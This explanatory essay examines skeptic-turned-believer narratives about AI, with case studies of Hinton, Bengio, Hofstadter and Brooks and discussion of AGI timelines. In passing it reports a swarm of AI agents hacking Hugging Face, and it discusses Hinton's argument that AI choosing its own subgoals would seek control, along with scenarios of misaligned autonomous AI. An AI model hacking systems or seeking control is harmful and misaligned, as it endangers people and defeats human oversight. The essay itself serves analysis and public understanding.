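# The skeptic-turned-believer conversion narrative in writing about AI

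## What a conversion story about AI is

A conversion narrative is a first-person account of giving up one belief for an opposing one. Since 2023, many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have published such accounts, including researchers, newspaper columnists, programmers and podcasters. In most of them, the writer used to doubt that AI would soon amount to much, but something changed their mind and they now expect enormous change within years. The example below is invented and condenses the form into one paragraph.

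> For ten years I told anyone who asked that "general" AI was a marketing term. I have built databases for a living since 1998, and I have seen several technologies that were supposed to change everything. Then in January I gave a coding agent a bug my team had failed to fix since the summer, and went to lunch. When I came back, the tests were passing. I spent a month looking for the catch. I gave it harder bugs, told my colleagues the fix was luck, and reread my old posts for comfort. I now think machines will do most of what you and I do before my daughter leaves school. If you think this is hype, I understand, because I used to make the same arguments, but I'd ask you to try it for a week.

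### The parts of the form

The databases man's story has six parts: an earlier doubt, his standing to judge, a turning event, a period of resistance, a new conviction, and an appeal to readers who still doubt. Real examples mostly follow that order, though few have all six parts. The form is much older than computers. Puritan churches in New England heard similar accounts from people who wanted to join. Some writers on AI clearly know they are using this form. Moore (2026) opens *From AI Skeptic to AI Convert* with "Three months. Total reversal" and then outlines why Moore was a skeptic, how that skepticism began to weaken, the epiphanies, and the remaining concerns.

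A writer's earlier doubt counts for more when readers can look it up. In April 2023 the computer scientist Donald Knuth put twenty questions to the chatbot ChatGPT, which, according to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, made up the chapter structure of a Leon Uris novel. In March 2026 Knuth announced that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", in a passage reposted by Willison (2026), a programmer with a long-running weblog. Knuth's note has a doubt and a turning event, and his reputation gives him standing, but the note makes no appeal to others.

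A narrator's credibility can come from expertise or from hostility to AI. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, quotes Adam Tornhill, who mentions almost four decades of programming before he describes giving up writing code by hand. *I used AI. It worked. I hated it* (2026) starts with its author, a security specialist, declaring himself "as anti-genAI as it gets", which gives readers who would discount an enthusiast's praise less reason to discount his.

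A turning event may be an experience, a result or an argument. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes going from optimism to alarm, partly by working through what political leverage people have left once the economy no longer needs their labour. A writer who includes the resistance shows readers that they did not give in easily. The appeal at the end may well persuade readers. In an experiment on genetically modified food, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a convert's story swayed viewers more than plain advocacy did.

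### Useful, near, dangerous

In the invented story, a man watches an agent fix some bugs and, within a month, makes a large leap to the conclusion that machines will soon do most people's work. Such stories often treat three separate claims as one: that AI is useful, that human-level or superhuman AI is near, and that AI is dangerous. A writer can come to believe one of these without changing their mind about the others.

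*I used AI. It worked. I hated it* is among the clearest examples of a conversion story. Its author runs a small online school and needed software to issue course certificates. He built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program that writes and runs code with little supervision), and read every line it produced. The job took three weeks; a project of similar size had once taken him about six months. The code is in use, and when he told the model to audit its own work, it found a flaw that he says he would have missed. He changed his mind only about AI's usefulness for code, and he sees no reason to expect the same success in law or medicine. He had always been convinced that AI was dangerous, by which he means copyright theft, lost skills, and harm to society and the environment, and he would still disinvent it if he could. White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*,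 similarly describes a "yawning gap" between tools that are handy for some things and the stories AI companies tell.

A writer who moves from "useful" to "near" must also assume that skill at code will carry over to other work. Wiblin treats this as one of the big open questions in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from July of that year. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, and most jobs are not like that. One of his examples, which he counts as a partial success, is a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs put under an AI manager. The manager hired two baristas and got through Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no means of cooking, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

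The conclusion that AI is dangerous requires a premise about what the machines, or the people using them, would do. In 2023 Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, argued that language models could not destroy humanity because all they could do was talk. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years later, he says he missed that code is a language too, and that a model that writes and runs code can act. His worst fear is now a terrorist who uses AI to design viruses. He still thinks a robot uprising is some way off and expects a truly advanced AI to prefer coexistence. He grew more alarmed because the tools became more useful, and the danger he fears most does not require superintelligence.

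### What is supposed to be near

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. People disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term a "constantly moving goalpost". It requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" and proposes testing machines with the sets of questions that psychologists use on people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts from the same complaint but proposes evaluating systems against a taxonomy of human cognition. The novelist Robin Sloan, in a passage that Willison quoted in January 2026, declared that AGI had already arrived, because language models are general while earlier systems each had a single purpose. The narrator of a conversion story who adopts Sloan's definition can therefore go from "AGI is far off" to "AGI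 is here" without learning anything new about any machine.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined *transformative AI* by its effect rather than by comparison with people, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that only sped up science could qualify while falling well short of AGI. *Superintelligence* is a higher bar, meaning AI that is better than the best human experts in every field.

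*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that progress speeds itself up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says nobody has reached it. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, but people still chose most of the goals. The idea connects a programmer's story about a bug to the wider future, because writing code is a large part of AI research. But Wiblin points out that a laboratory with unlimited free programmers would still run short of chips for its experiments.

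A person can accept some steps in this chain and reject others. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation of society as distinct views, each with its own assumption about speed. Someone could accept that AI will soon automate AI research and still expect the rest of society to change as slowly as it did with the adoption of electricity.

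A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. It is most useful when it includes a definition, a date and a probability. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. It is hard to say whether that makes him a doubter or a believer. Conversion stories need both, so they tend to leave out people like him.

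### The change of mind and the account of it

People write conversion stories after they have changed their minds, so even in an honest account, the believer chooses the turning event and describes the former doubter. Tornhill dates his last hand-written code to "sometime in late 2025" and adds that he was not aware of it at the time. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, likewise calls the model that changed his working habits consequential "with hindsight".

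Smith is unusually frank that what his readers saw as one conversion was both a change of tone and a change of belief. He wrote his 2026 post because readers had noticed his gloom and asked what changed his mind. His first answer is "I was in a worse mood", because his rabbit was sick. He explains that he had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity, and that week he made it sound sadder. He then says that his worry about code and viruses really had grown.

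A writer can also believe AI is dangerous years before feeling it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author found a well-known list of arguments for AI catastrophe intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about it. The danger felt real only after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a shorter account would probably have left out the four years in between.

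A conversion story is therefore good evidence of what the writer believes now, but weaker evidence of what caused the belief. Readers can compare the story with what the writer published earlier. Smith's 2023 post, for example, is still available, and he thinks it was right about chatbots but "a big miss" on code.

### Why the stories became common

Conversion stories about AI often refer to the same four developments. The first two are OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. The third came in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models, and Willison found that coding agents had become reliable enough for daily work. The fourth is the mathematical results of 2026. In May of that year, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which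 asks how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

At each marker, a great many people experienced the same turning event at once. The agents of November 2025 also arrived just before the holidays, when, as *November Inflection* notes, people who were too busy to play with AI at work had time to do so. Doubt had also been common. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said that it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, Wiblin recounts, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

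AI itself probably changed much less in those two months than opinion about it did. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into one score, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster from September 2024 onward, with no comparable change of pace in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* contrasts "noisy swings in sentiment" with tools that got a bit more useful every month. Wiblin attributes the sudden astonishment to the way errors compound. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that fails 2% of steps finishes the task about 36% of the time, and an agent that fails 0.5% of steps finishes it about 78% of the time. Somewhere between those success rates, handing over the work becomes better than doing it yourself. A programmer who was amazed in December 2025 may be right that AI had passed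 that threshold, but their amazement is little evidence of whether progress had sped up.

By November 2026 the conversion story was familiar enough to draw readers to a news article. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by the military news site Defense One, puts the confession in its headline, ahead of the forecast that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year.

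### Questions to put to each case

The same five questions apply to every convert:

- What did the writer believe before?
- What record is there of that belief?
- What changed it?
- How far did it move?
- Who gains from the telling?

A vague doubt such as "AI is overhyped" is easy to give up because it could refer to share prices, chatbots or the end of work. A recorded number is much better because anyone with the old forecast can check later claims against it. In March 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the world was at about the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, meaning near the fast edge of what he had then thought likely.

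How much an event should change someone's mind depends on what they already expected. An *update* is a change, in response to evidence, in how probable someone thinks a claim is. The same evidence can produce a large update in one person and none in another. Wiblin classed the unit distance result as "ambiguous" because he already expected AI to be good at mathematics. Over the first half of 2026, all the evidence together shortened his timelines to AGI by about a year, which is a real change but would make a poor conversion story. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin lists the views she changed separately from those she kept. She now thinks she seriously underrated the AI industry, but she still thinks that invention requires physical experiments and that current models lack real agency.

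Anthropic stands to gain from describing its model's progress because it sells the model, and a newsletter writer with a dramatic reversal to report may gain subscribers. Often the interests are mixed. In *I used AI. It worked. I hated it*, the writer expected some readers to call him a monster or a hypocrite. But his day job had become that of an "AI security expert", and he says he could not do it without knowing these tools intimately.

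## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, 2023: researchers who shortened their estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. A neural network consists of many simple units and learns by strengthening some of the connections between them and weakening others. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio each said publicly that machines might overtake people within 5 to 20 years, and newspapers reported both statements as reversals.

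Neither man had ever doubted neural networks. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) says Hinton kept working on them through decades when most researchers thought them mildly interesting at best. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio dates the start of his research to 1986 and says he always worked on the hypothesis that a few simple principles might explain intelligence. Both men had long believed that AI would be useful, but they had doubts about timing and, in Bengio's case, about whether the danger was urgent.

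### What Hinton had said before

In about 2016, a writer for the University of Toronto's news service asked Hinton when machines would surpass the brain. Robinson's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he said they would do so eventually, one ability at a time, but that it might be "a very long time" before they understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do. He also thought a machine takeover was a long way off and that autonomous weapons were a far more urgent problem. Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* says he used to think machines smarter than people were up to 50 years away.

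In May 2023 Hinton left Google, where he had worked for ten years, and gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview quoted in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023). He now thought machines were very close to human intelligence and would go well past it.

One of the events that changed Hinton's mind was seeing PaLM, a language model built at Google, explain why a joke was funny. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that this shocked him. Rothman tells a similar story about ChatGPT. Hinton had written an email calling Fox News an "oxy moron", and asked the chatbot what he meant. Once he pointed out the space, it explained that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin.

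When Hinton abandoned a belief he had held for most of fifty years, he could point to a test he had described in public beforehand, which few converts can do. He later said that explaining jokes "had always been a criterion for me", a remark recorded in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. The Toronto interview supports this, since he named jokes there as a late milestone about seven years before a machine reached it.

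"Suddenly" is less accurate. Time (2023) reported that Hinton had a "slow eureka moment" over February. He had long thought it possible that the learning rule in neural networks was better than the brain's, as he had already said in the Toronto interview, and in 2023 he came to believe it.

### The digital-copies argument

Hinton used to think the brain was better than artificial neural networks, and that the networks would improve as they became more like it. His technical reason for changing his mind concerns how knowledge is transferred.

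A trained network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, store what it has learned. Digital computers calculate exactly, so a thousand machines with the same weights will run identical copies of one model. Each copy can read different text and work out how its weights should change. The copies then exchange those changes and all apply the combined result, so each learns from everything that any of them read. Because they are still identical, they can repeat the process. In a BBC interview quoted by Taylor (2023) in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, Hinton compared this to having 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns.

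People cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired the same way. They have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to rebuild it. In a talk reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton gave the example of teaching someone quantum mechanics, which he called "a long, painful process".

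Bengio, who adopts the argument, estimates that human speech carries 39 bits per second. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Sending them would take about 13,000 years at the rate of speech, and 40 seconds over a data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits per second.

Hinton also estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a brain, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Hamilton reports that he suggested such models might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do. This argument is weaker than the one about copying, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may explain its wide knowledge. Hinton's answer was that these systems also learn new things quickly once trained.

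Bengio concludes from the copying argument that machines which reach human level will not stop there. The argument is a good reason to expect that, but it doesn't show when machines will reach that level. In principle, copies of a network could share weights just as well in the years when, as Hinton told Rothman, his networks could do nothing better than a child. Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years must have come mostly from seeing what the new models could do.

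### Bengio's account

Bengio published his essay in August 2023, some months after the change it describes. The essay starts in 2019, when he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio says that he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him or his career. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and that society would enjoy the benefits of weaker systems long before then. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he continued his own work.

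That work was on what psychologists call system 2, the slow, deliberate reasoning that he thought neural networks lacked. So when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found cases where it was incoherent, which suggested that system 2 was still far off. Within a month or two, however, he was more impressed than reassured. The model had largely mastered language, which he had not expected at all, and it could usually at least appear to reason.

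GPT-4 followed in March and was plainly better at reasoning. Bengio thought its makers had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. This counted against arguments in his own papers that networks needed some missing ingredient. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that might close the remaining gap. He now put human-level AI at "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

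In spring 2023, Bengio signed an open letter asking for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

The size of Bengio's update is hard to determine. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, gives his old range as 20 to 100 years. There he attaches 95% confidence to the new range and applies it to superhuman rather than human-level intelligence. If both ranges were 90% intervals, with a 5% chance left over at each end, his probability of such AI arriving within 20 years would have risen from 5% to 95%. The odds would have gone from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. To justify that change, what he observed that winter would have to be 361 times more likely if the technology was less than 20 years away than if it was not. Two chatbots and a promising research project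 are probably not evidence that strong. The old range was more plausibly a rough impression from someone who, by his own account, had paid little attention to the question.

The FAQ also has a way to work out how timing affects danger. Bengio asks readers for the probabilities of four statements:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
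- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Someone who puts A at 5%, B and C at 50% each, and D at 80% gets a risk of 0.75%. If they raise A to 50%, the risk becomes 7.5%, although they have learned nothing new about how such machines would behave. A person who already accepted Russell's argument, as Bengio did, could therefore become much more worried just by changing his mind about the date.

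Much of the essay is about why the change was hard. Bengio writes that most people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to think their work may have contributed to something destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for comforting arguments. He mentions a 20-month-old grandchild he often thinks about, and says that some days he wishes he could push the subject away. In Time, he compared the experience to learning that you have been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

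He also says that cognitive biases most likely still affect his thinking, and includes himself among those who should examine the emotions behind their certainty. Wanting to feel good about his work may once have made him complacent, but his new view was at least not the comfortable one. Love for a grandchild is a reason to care about a risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

### The headlines

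On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Bengio opens his essay by denying that he ever said this. He says he told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful for society. He meant that he was reconsidering whether his work matched his values.

Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, quotes more of the BBC interview, including Bengio's sentence "You could say I feel lost." Bengio then said that one has to keep going and discuss the problem with others. The word "lost" therefore seems to have been his, while the BBC connected it to his life's work. Pringle's headline attributes "regrets" to Bengio, but he mentions none in the remarks the article quotes.

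Hinton had much the same experience. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) said in its headline that he "regrets his life's work". That week he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." He explained that working on AI had been a wise decision at the time because the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote. Hamilton writes that he resigned specifically to share his concerns, but Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons: he was 75 and found technical work harder, he wanted to be able to praise Google credibly, and he wanted to speak without censoring himself. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* calls one of his realizations a "Damascene moment", a reference to the conversion of St Paul.

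On Twitter, Hinton gave his forecast of 5 to 20 years "without much confidence" and added that he might be totally wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, complained at the time that people were discussing his fear and overlooking his uncertainty.

### LeCun's disagreement

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had seen the same models but was not alarmed. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes him predicting "a new renaissance for humanity". He completely disagreed that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter. He was open to regulation of products but saw no point in slowing research.

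LeCun's argument goes back to a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, which Pringle quotes. He and his co-author wrote that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They said people associate intelligence with that drive because the two evolved together in primates.

Hinton's case for danger does not need an inborn drive, though. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control, so a system that can set its own subgoals is likely to choose control as one of them. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether people build systems that choose their own subgoals and whether they can limit those choices. A model's ability to explain a joke is evidence of how capable it is but does little to settle either question, so LeCun could have accepted the estimate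 of 5 to 20 years without being afraid.

### Where they stood in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Hinton gave the same range he had given in 2023, saying that "between five and 20 years" was a reasonable bet for AGI, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). Because he was counting from a later year, his forecast had moved from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045.

By late 2026 Hinton sounded more urgent. In an October podcast, summarized in Chinese by 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said governments might have only a year or two left to prepare regulation and safety measures, and that companies should have to prove frontier models safe before release, as drug makers do. He did not offer this as a date for superintelligence. He also said he had given GPT a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm, and that it designed and ran the experiments in minutes. The same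 work would once have taken him a week.

A month later, a Danish news story, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), ran under a headline in which Hinton warns that AI will kill us in three years. The photo caption quotes him more mildly, as saying that these things are getting smarter than us and that we should really worry. He does seem to have become less sure that developing AI was worthwhile. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* takes its title from his remark that it might have been better never to develop it.

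Bengio is still worried too. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and Hinton joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. LeCun, who had long argued that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue a different design.

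### What their authority is worth

These stories are persuasive mostly because of who told them. Expertise in building neural networks does help answer part of the question. When GPT-4 reasoned better without any apparent new principle, Bengio could recognize, as most newspaper readers could not, that this weakened one of his own technical arguments.

It is less clear that such expertise helps with predicting dates. The Toronto interview offers a small test, because Hinton made predictions there about both the size of networks and their abilities. He said that researchers, who then struggled to train networks with more than a billion weights, would manage a trillion within five years. Judging by his 2023 estimate of ChatGPT's size, he was about right. His prediction about jokes was badly wrong. He foresaw how large networks would become but not what they would be able to do at that size,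 and a forecast of when machines will outthink people is mainly a forecast of their abilities.

In a conversation reported by Fortune, Hinton compared predicting AI to driving in fog. He said the next year or two are clear, but "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen". Most of his estimated range of 5 to 20 years is more than 10 years out.

Experts as a group have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted several later milestones remarkably well, including AI that could write high school history essays by 2023. The article's author says he would be in awe of them if not for a second survey.

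The two conversions also count for less than two independent pieces of evidence. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", but they were reacting to the same few models, and by August Bengio was citing Hinton for the copying argument. LeCun, who had the same training and won the same prize, disagreed about the danger. Knowledge of neural networks is only part of what a forecaster needs to judge that danger. Bengio himself says that estimating the four probabilities in his poll takes a background in several fields besides AI.

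Hinton and Bengio both shortened their estimates, but their forecasts differed. In a 2024 lecture reported by Analytics India Magazine, Hinton gave AI a 50% chance of becoming smarter than people within 20 years. Bengio's 90% interval implies at least a 90% chance of human-level AI over the same period.

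## Douglas Hofstadter and David Brooks, 2023: a change of mind retold by others

Unlike Bengio, Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, did not write his own account of changing his mind. He answered questions on a podcast in June 2023, and within two weeks other people had turned his answers into a conversion story that reached the opinion pages of the *New York Times*.

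Hofstadter made his name with *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book that won a Pulitzer Prize. In it he tries to explain how a brain whose parts are not conscious can produce a self. He argues that a system becomes an "I" by representing itself, much as the logician Kurt Gödel wrote a statement about numbers that also refers to itself. Hofstadter calls this a strange loop.

### What he had said about AI

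Hofstadter always thought that a machine could think in principle. He complained that AI researchers had lost interest in how thinking works and only wanted machines that performed well. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) quotes a profile in which the journalist James Somers wrote that "AI changed, and Hofstadter didn't change with it". In January 2018 Hofstadter wrote in *The Atlantic* that Google's translation program did not even know that words stand for things.

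He was just as critical of GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. For *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay in *The Economist*, he and a colleague asked it nonsensical questions. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and gave a date for the second time Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but added "please don't hold me to this", because the world was changing faster than he had expected.

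In *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reports trying some of Hofstadter's trick questions, which earlier models had failed, on GPT-4 and finding that it got them right.

### The interview

In *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of the podcast Getting2Alpha, Kim asked Hofstadter which ideas from his book mattered most for people now entering AI. He answered with an argument about meaning that goes back to a program he wrote in the 1960s, which strung random words together in grammatical order. He decided that its sentences meant nothing because the words did not track anything in the world. He came to think that symbols acquire meaning when they match things in the world consistently over a long time. Much of what chatbots write now passes that test. He reasoned that if there is meaning, there are ideas, and that ideas imply thinking, which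 brings some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knows how far down the machines are.

He then told Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected anything even remotely like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, and had never imagined that computers would surpass people. He had also believed that the mind was too complex for anything much simpler to match. Language models especially surprised him because they are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. He would never have thought that such a network could produce deep thinking, which is understandable because his theory of the self depends on loops. But language models are a little more loop-like than he suggested, since they take each word they produce as input for the next.

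Clever machines may not mean that the human mind is simpler than it seemed. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Hofstadter concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had realized and that human intelligence was as profound as ever. He could have said the same about fluent prose in 2023, but he told Kim that perhaps the mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined. A machine's performance can't settle which conclusion is right, because it shows only that one kind of system can do the task.

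Asked what he meant by "soon", Hofstadter said that part of him thought five years, part of him 20, and part of him had no idea. Hinton and Bengio gave the same numbers, but Hofstadter attached no probability to them. He was much clearer about his feelings. Every day he thought about being eclipsed, and he hated it and was more depressed than he had been for a very long time. Yet he said that current models "still make so many mistakes" that nobody could call them more intelligent than people. He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false when *n* is 1.

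### From the podcast to the *New York Times*

Few people seem to have noticed the interview until Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, posted excerpts on the forum LessWrong as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023). Gwern thought the new comments were of considerable interest because many people had trusted Hofstadter when he was dismissive of language models. Gwern wrote that Hofstadter had been saying such things in private since at least 2014. The post's title ended with "(June 2023)?", but the newsletter headline that Brooks saw a few days later had the same words without the date or question mark.

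David Brooks, a columnist at the *New York Times*, had spent the previous few months becoming what he calls a "limitationist", someone who thinks AI will be an amazing tool but no match for human intelligence. He had just come across Hofstadter's 2018 essay on translation and was happy to find that a scientist he admired agreed with him. Then he saw a headline about Hofstadter's change of mind. In *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*, Brooks (2023) concluded that ChatGPT and its peers had apparently "radically altered Hofstadter's thinking" in the five years since that essay.

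Brooks telephoned Hofstadter, who said that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me" and gave a more specific reason than any in the podcast. Hofstadter has long held that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. In Brooks's example, a columnist hears that you haven't read his column and replies that he didn't want you to read it anyway. You understand him when you think "sour grapes". According to Hofstadter, AI could not reliably do this two years earlier but now did it all the time. He has studied analogy for decades, so his opinion deserves some weight, although Brooks only paraphrases this claim and gives no examples of what the machines had done.

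Brooks objected that chatbots piggyback on human thought. He argued that people learn from love, loss and failure and put a little of what they learn into words, which the machine recombines without having learned anything that way itself. By the end of the column, Brooks wrote that Hofstadter "has not fully converted me". He thought he still believed the limitationist view, but "a lot less fervently than I did last week".

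Brooks mentions no new experience of his own with a machine, so it was Hofstadter's testimony that moved him. Giving it some weight was reasonable, since he thinks Hofstadter understands the human mind as well as anybody, and it would have been odd to welcome Hofstadter's opinion in 2018 and ignore it in 2023. The effect doesn't seem to have lasted. *Critique of 'Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't' by David Brooks* describes him as arguing in that later column that AI will never replace human intelligence. The critic complains that Brooks names no testable ability that AI will always lack.

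### The meeting in 2014

Brooks took the 2018 essay as a record of what Hofstadter used to believe, but Hofstadter was already frightened when he wrote it. Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begins with a prologue called "Terrified", about a meeting at Google in May 2014. Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis on analogy with Hofstadter. She describes him standing up in front of about 20 Google engineers, some of whom had gone into AI because of his book, and telling them: "I am terrified. Terrified." (She took her longer quotations from an interview with him afterwards, and says they match what he told the group.)

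His doubts had begun with chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that any program able to beat every human player would need general intelligence, and he told the engineers that he had been "dead wrong". Music upset him more. A program called EMI composed pieces in the style of famous composers, and he once had a pianist play one of its mazurkas and a little-known one by Chopin at the Eastman School of Music. Many of the faculty members present thought the program's piece was the real Chopin.

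As Mitchell understood him, Hofstadter feared that creativity and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, so that what he valued most in people was a "bag of tricks". He strongly doubted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI would soon improve itself past human level, but he also worried that Kurzweil might be right and that everyone would be caught off guard. He did not want his children to be "left in the dust". Nine years later he used both phrases again in the podcast.

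Mitchell left the meeting confused. She had believed that AI would not reach human level within a century, and she made herself re-examine that view. She had heard a fuller version of Hofstadter's fears than Brooks did, years earlier and in person, but it did not convert her. In 2022 she still said she worried about such scenarios much less than Hofstadter did.

### What changed in 2023

Hofstadter's fear of AI changed least. He told Kim that AI systems had started to give him pause "maybe 20 years ago", and by 2014 he was using the word "terrified". The fear wasn't new in 2023, though he may have felt it more often by then.

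Hofstadter did become more willing to talk about it, though the change was smaller than it looks. Mitchell had reported his remarks in the opening pages of a book four years before the podcast, which the contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum guessed was the first time he had said such things publicly. His own magazine essays had mostly been about what machines lacked, so someone who read only those would have had little idea of what he told the engineers.

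The largest change was in Hofstadter's estimate. In 2014 he thought Kurzweil might be right but probably wasn't. In 2023 he thought machines might overtake people within five years. He had found no concepts at all in GPT-3, but he now found some meaning, and therefore some thinking, in its successors. The change in his estimate can't be measured because he never gave a probability. His dates also refer to different things. The "decades" in *The Economist* were for a conscious machine that knows itself, and the "five years" were for one more intelligent than people.

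### GPT-4 writes as Hofstadter

On July 8, nine days after the interview appeared and five days before Brooks's column, *The Atlantic* published another essay by Hofstadter, *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI* (2023). A reader, Sami Al-Suwailem, had asked GPT-4 to explain in the first person why Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and had sent him the result for approval. Hofstadter called it "a travesty from top to bottom". In GPT-4's version, he celebrated an "intricate tapestry of ideas". The true story involves a 32-page letter he wrote to a friend during a car trip in 1972. The text also hardly mentioned the book's comic dialogues, which he thinks are the main reason people like it.

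Hofstadter generalized from this, writing that large language models "do not think up original ideas" and only rehash the words they took in during training. He found them "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakes, and he warned that trusting them as authorities would undermine the nature of truth.

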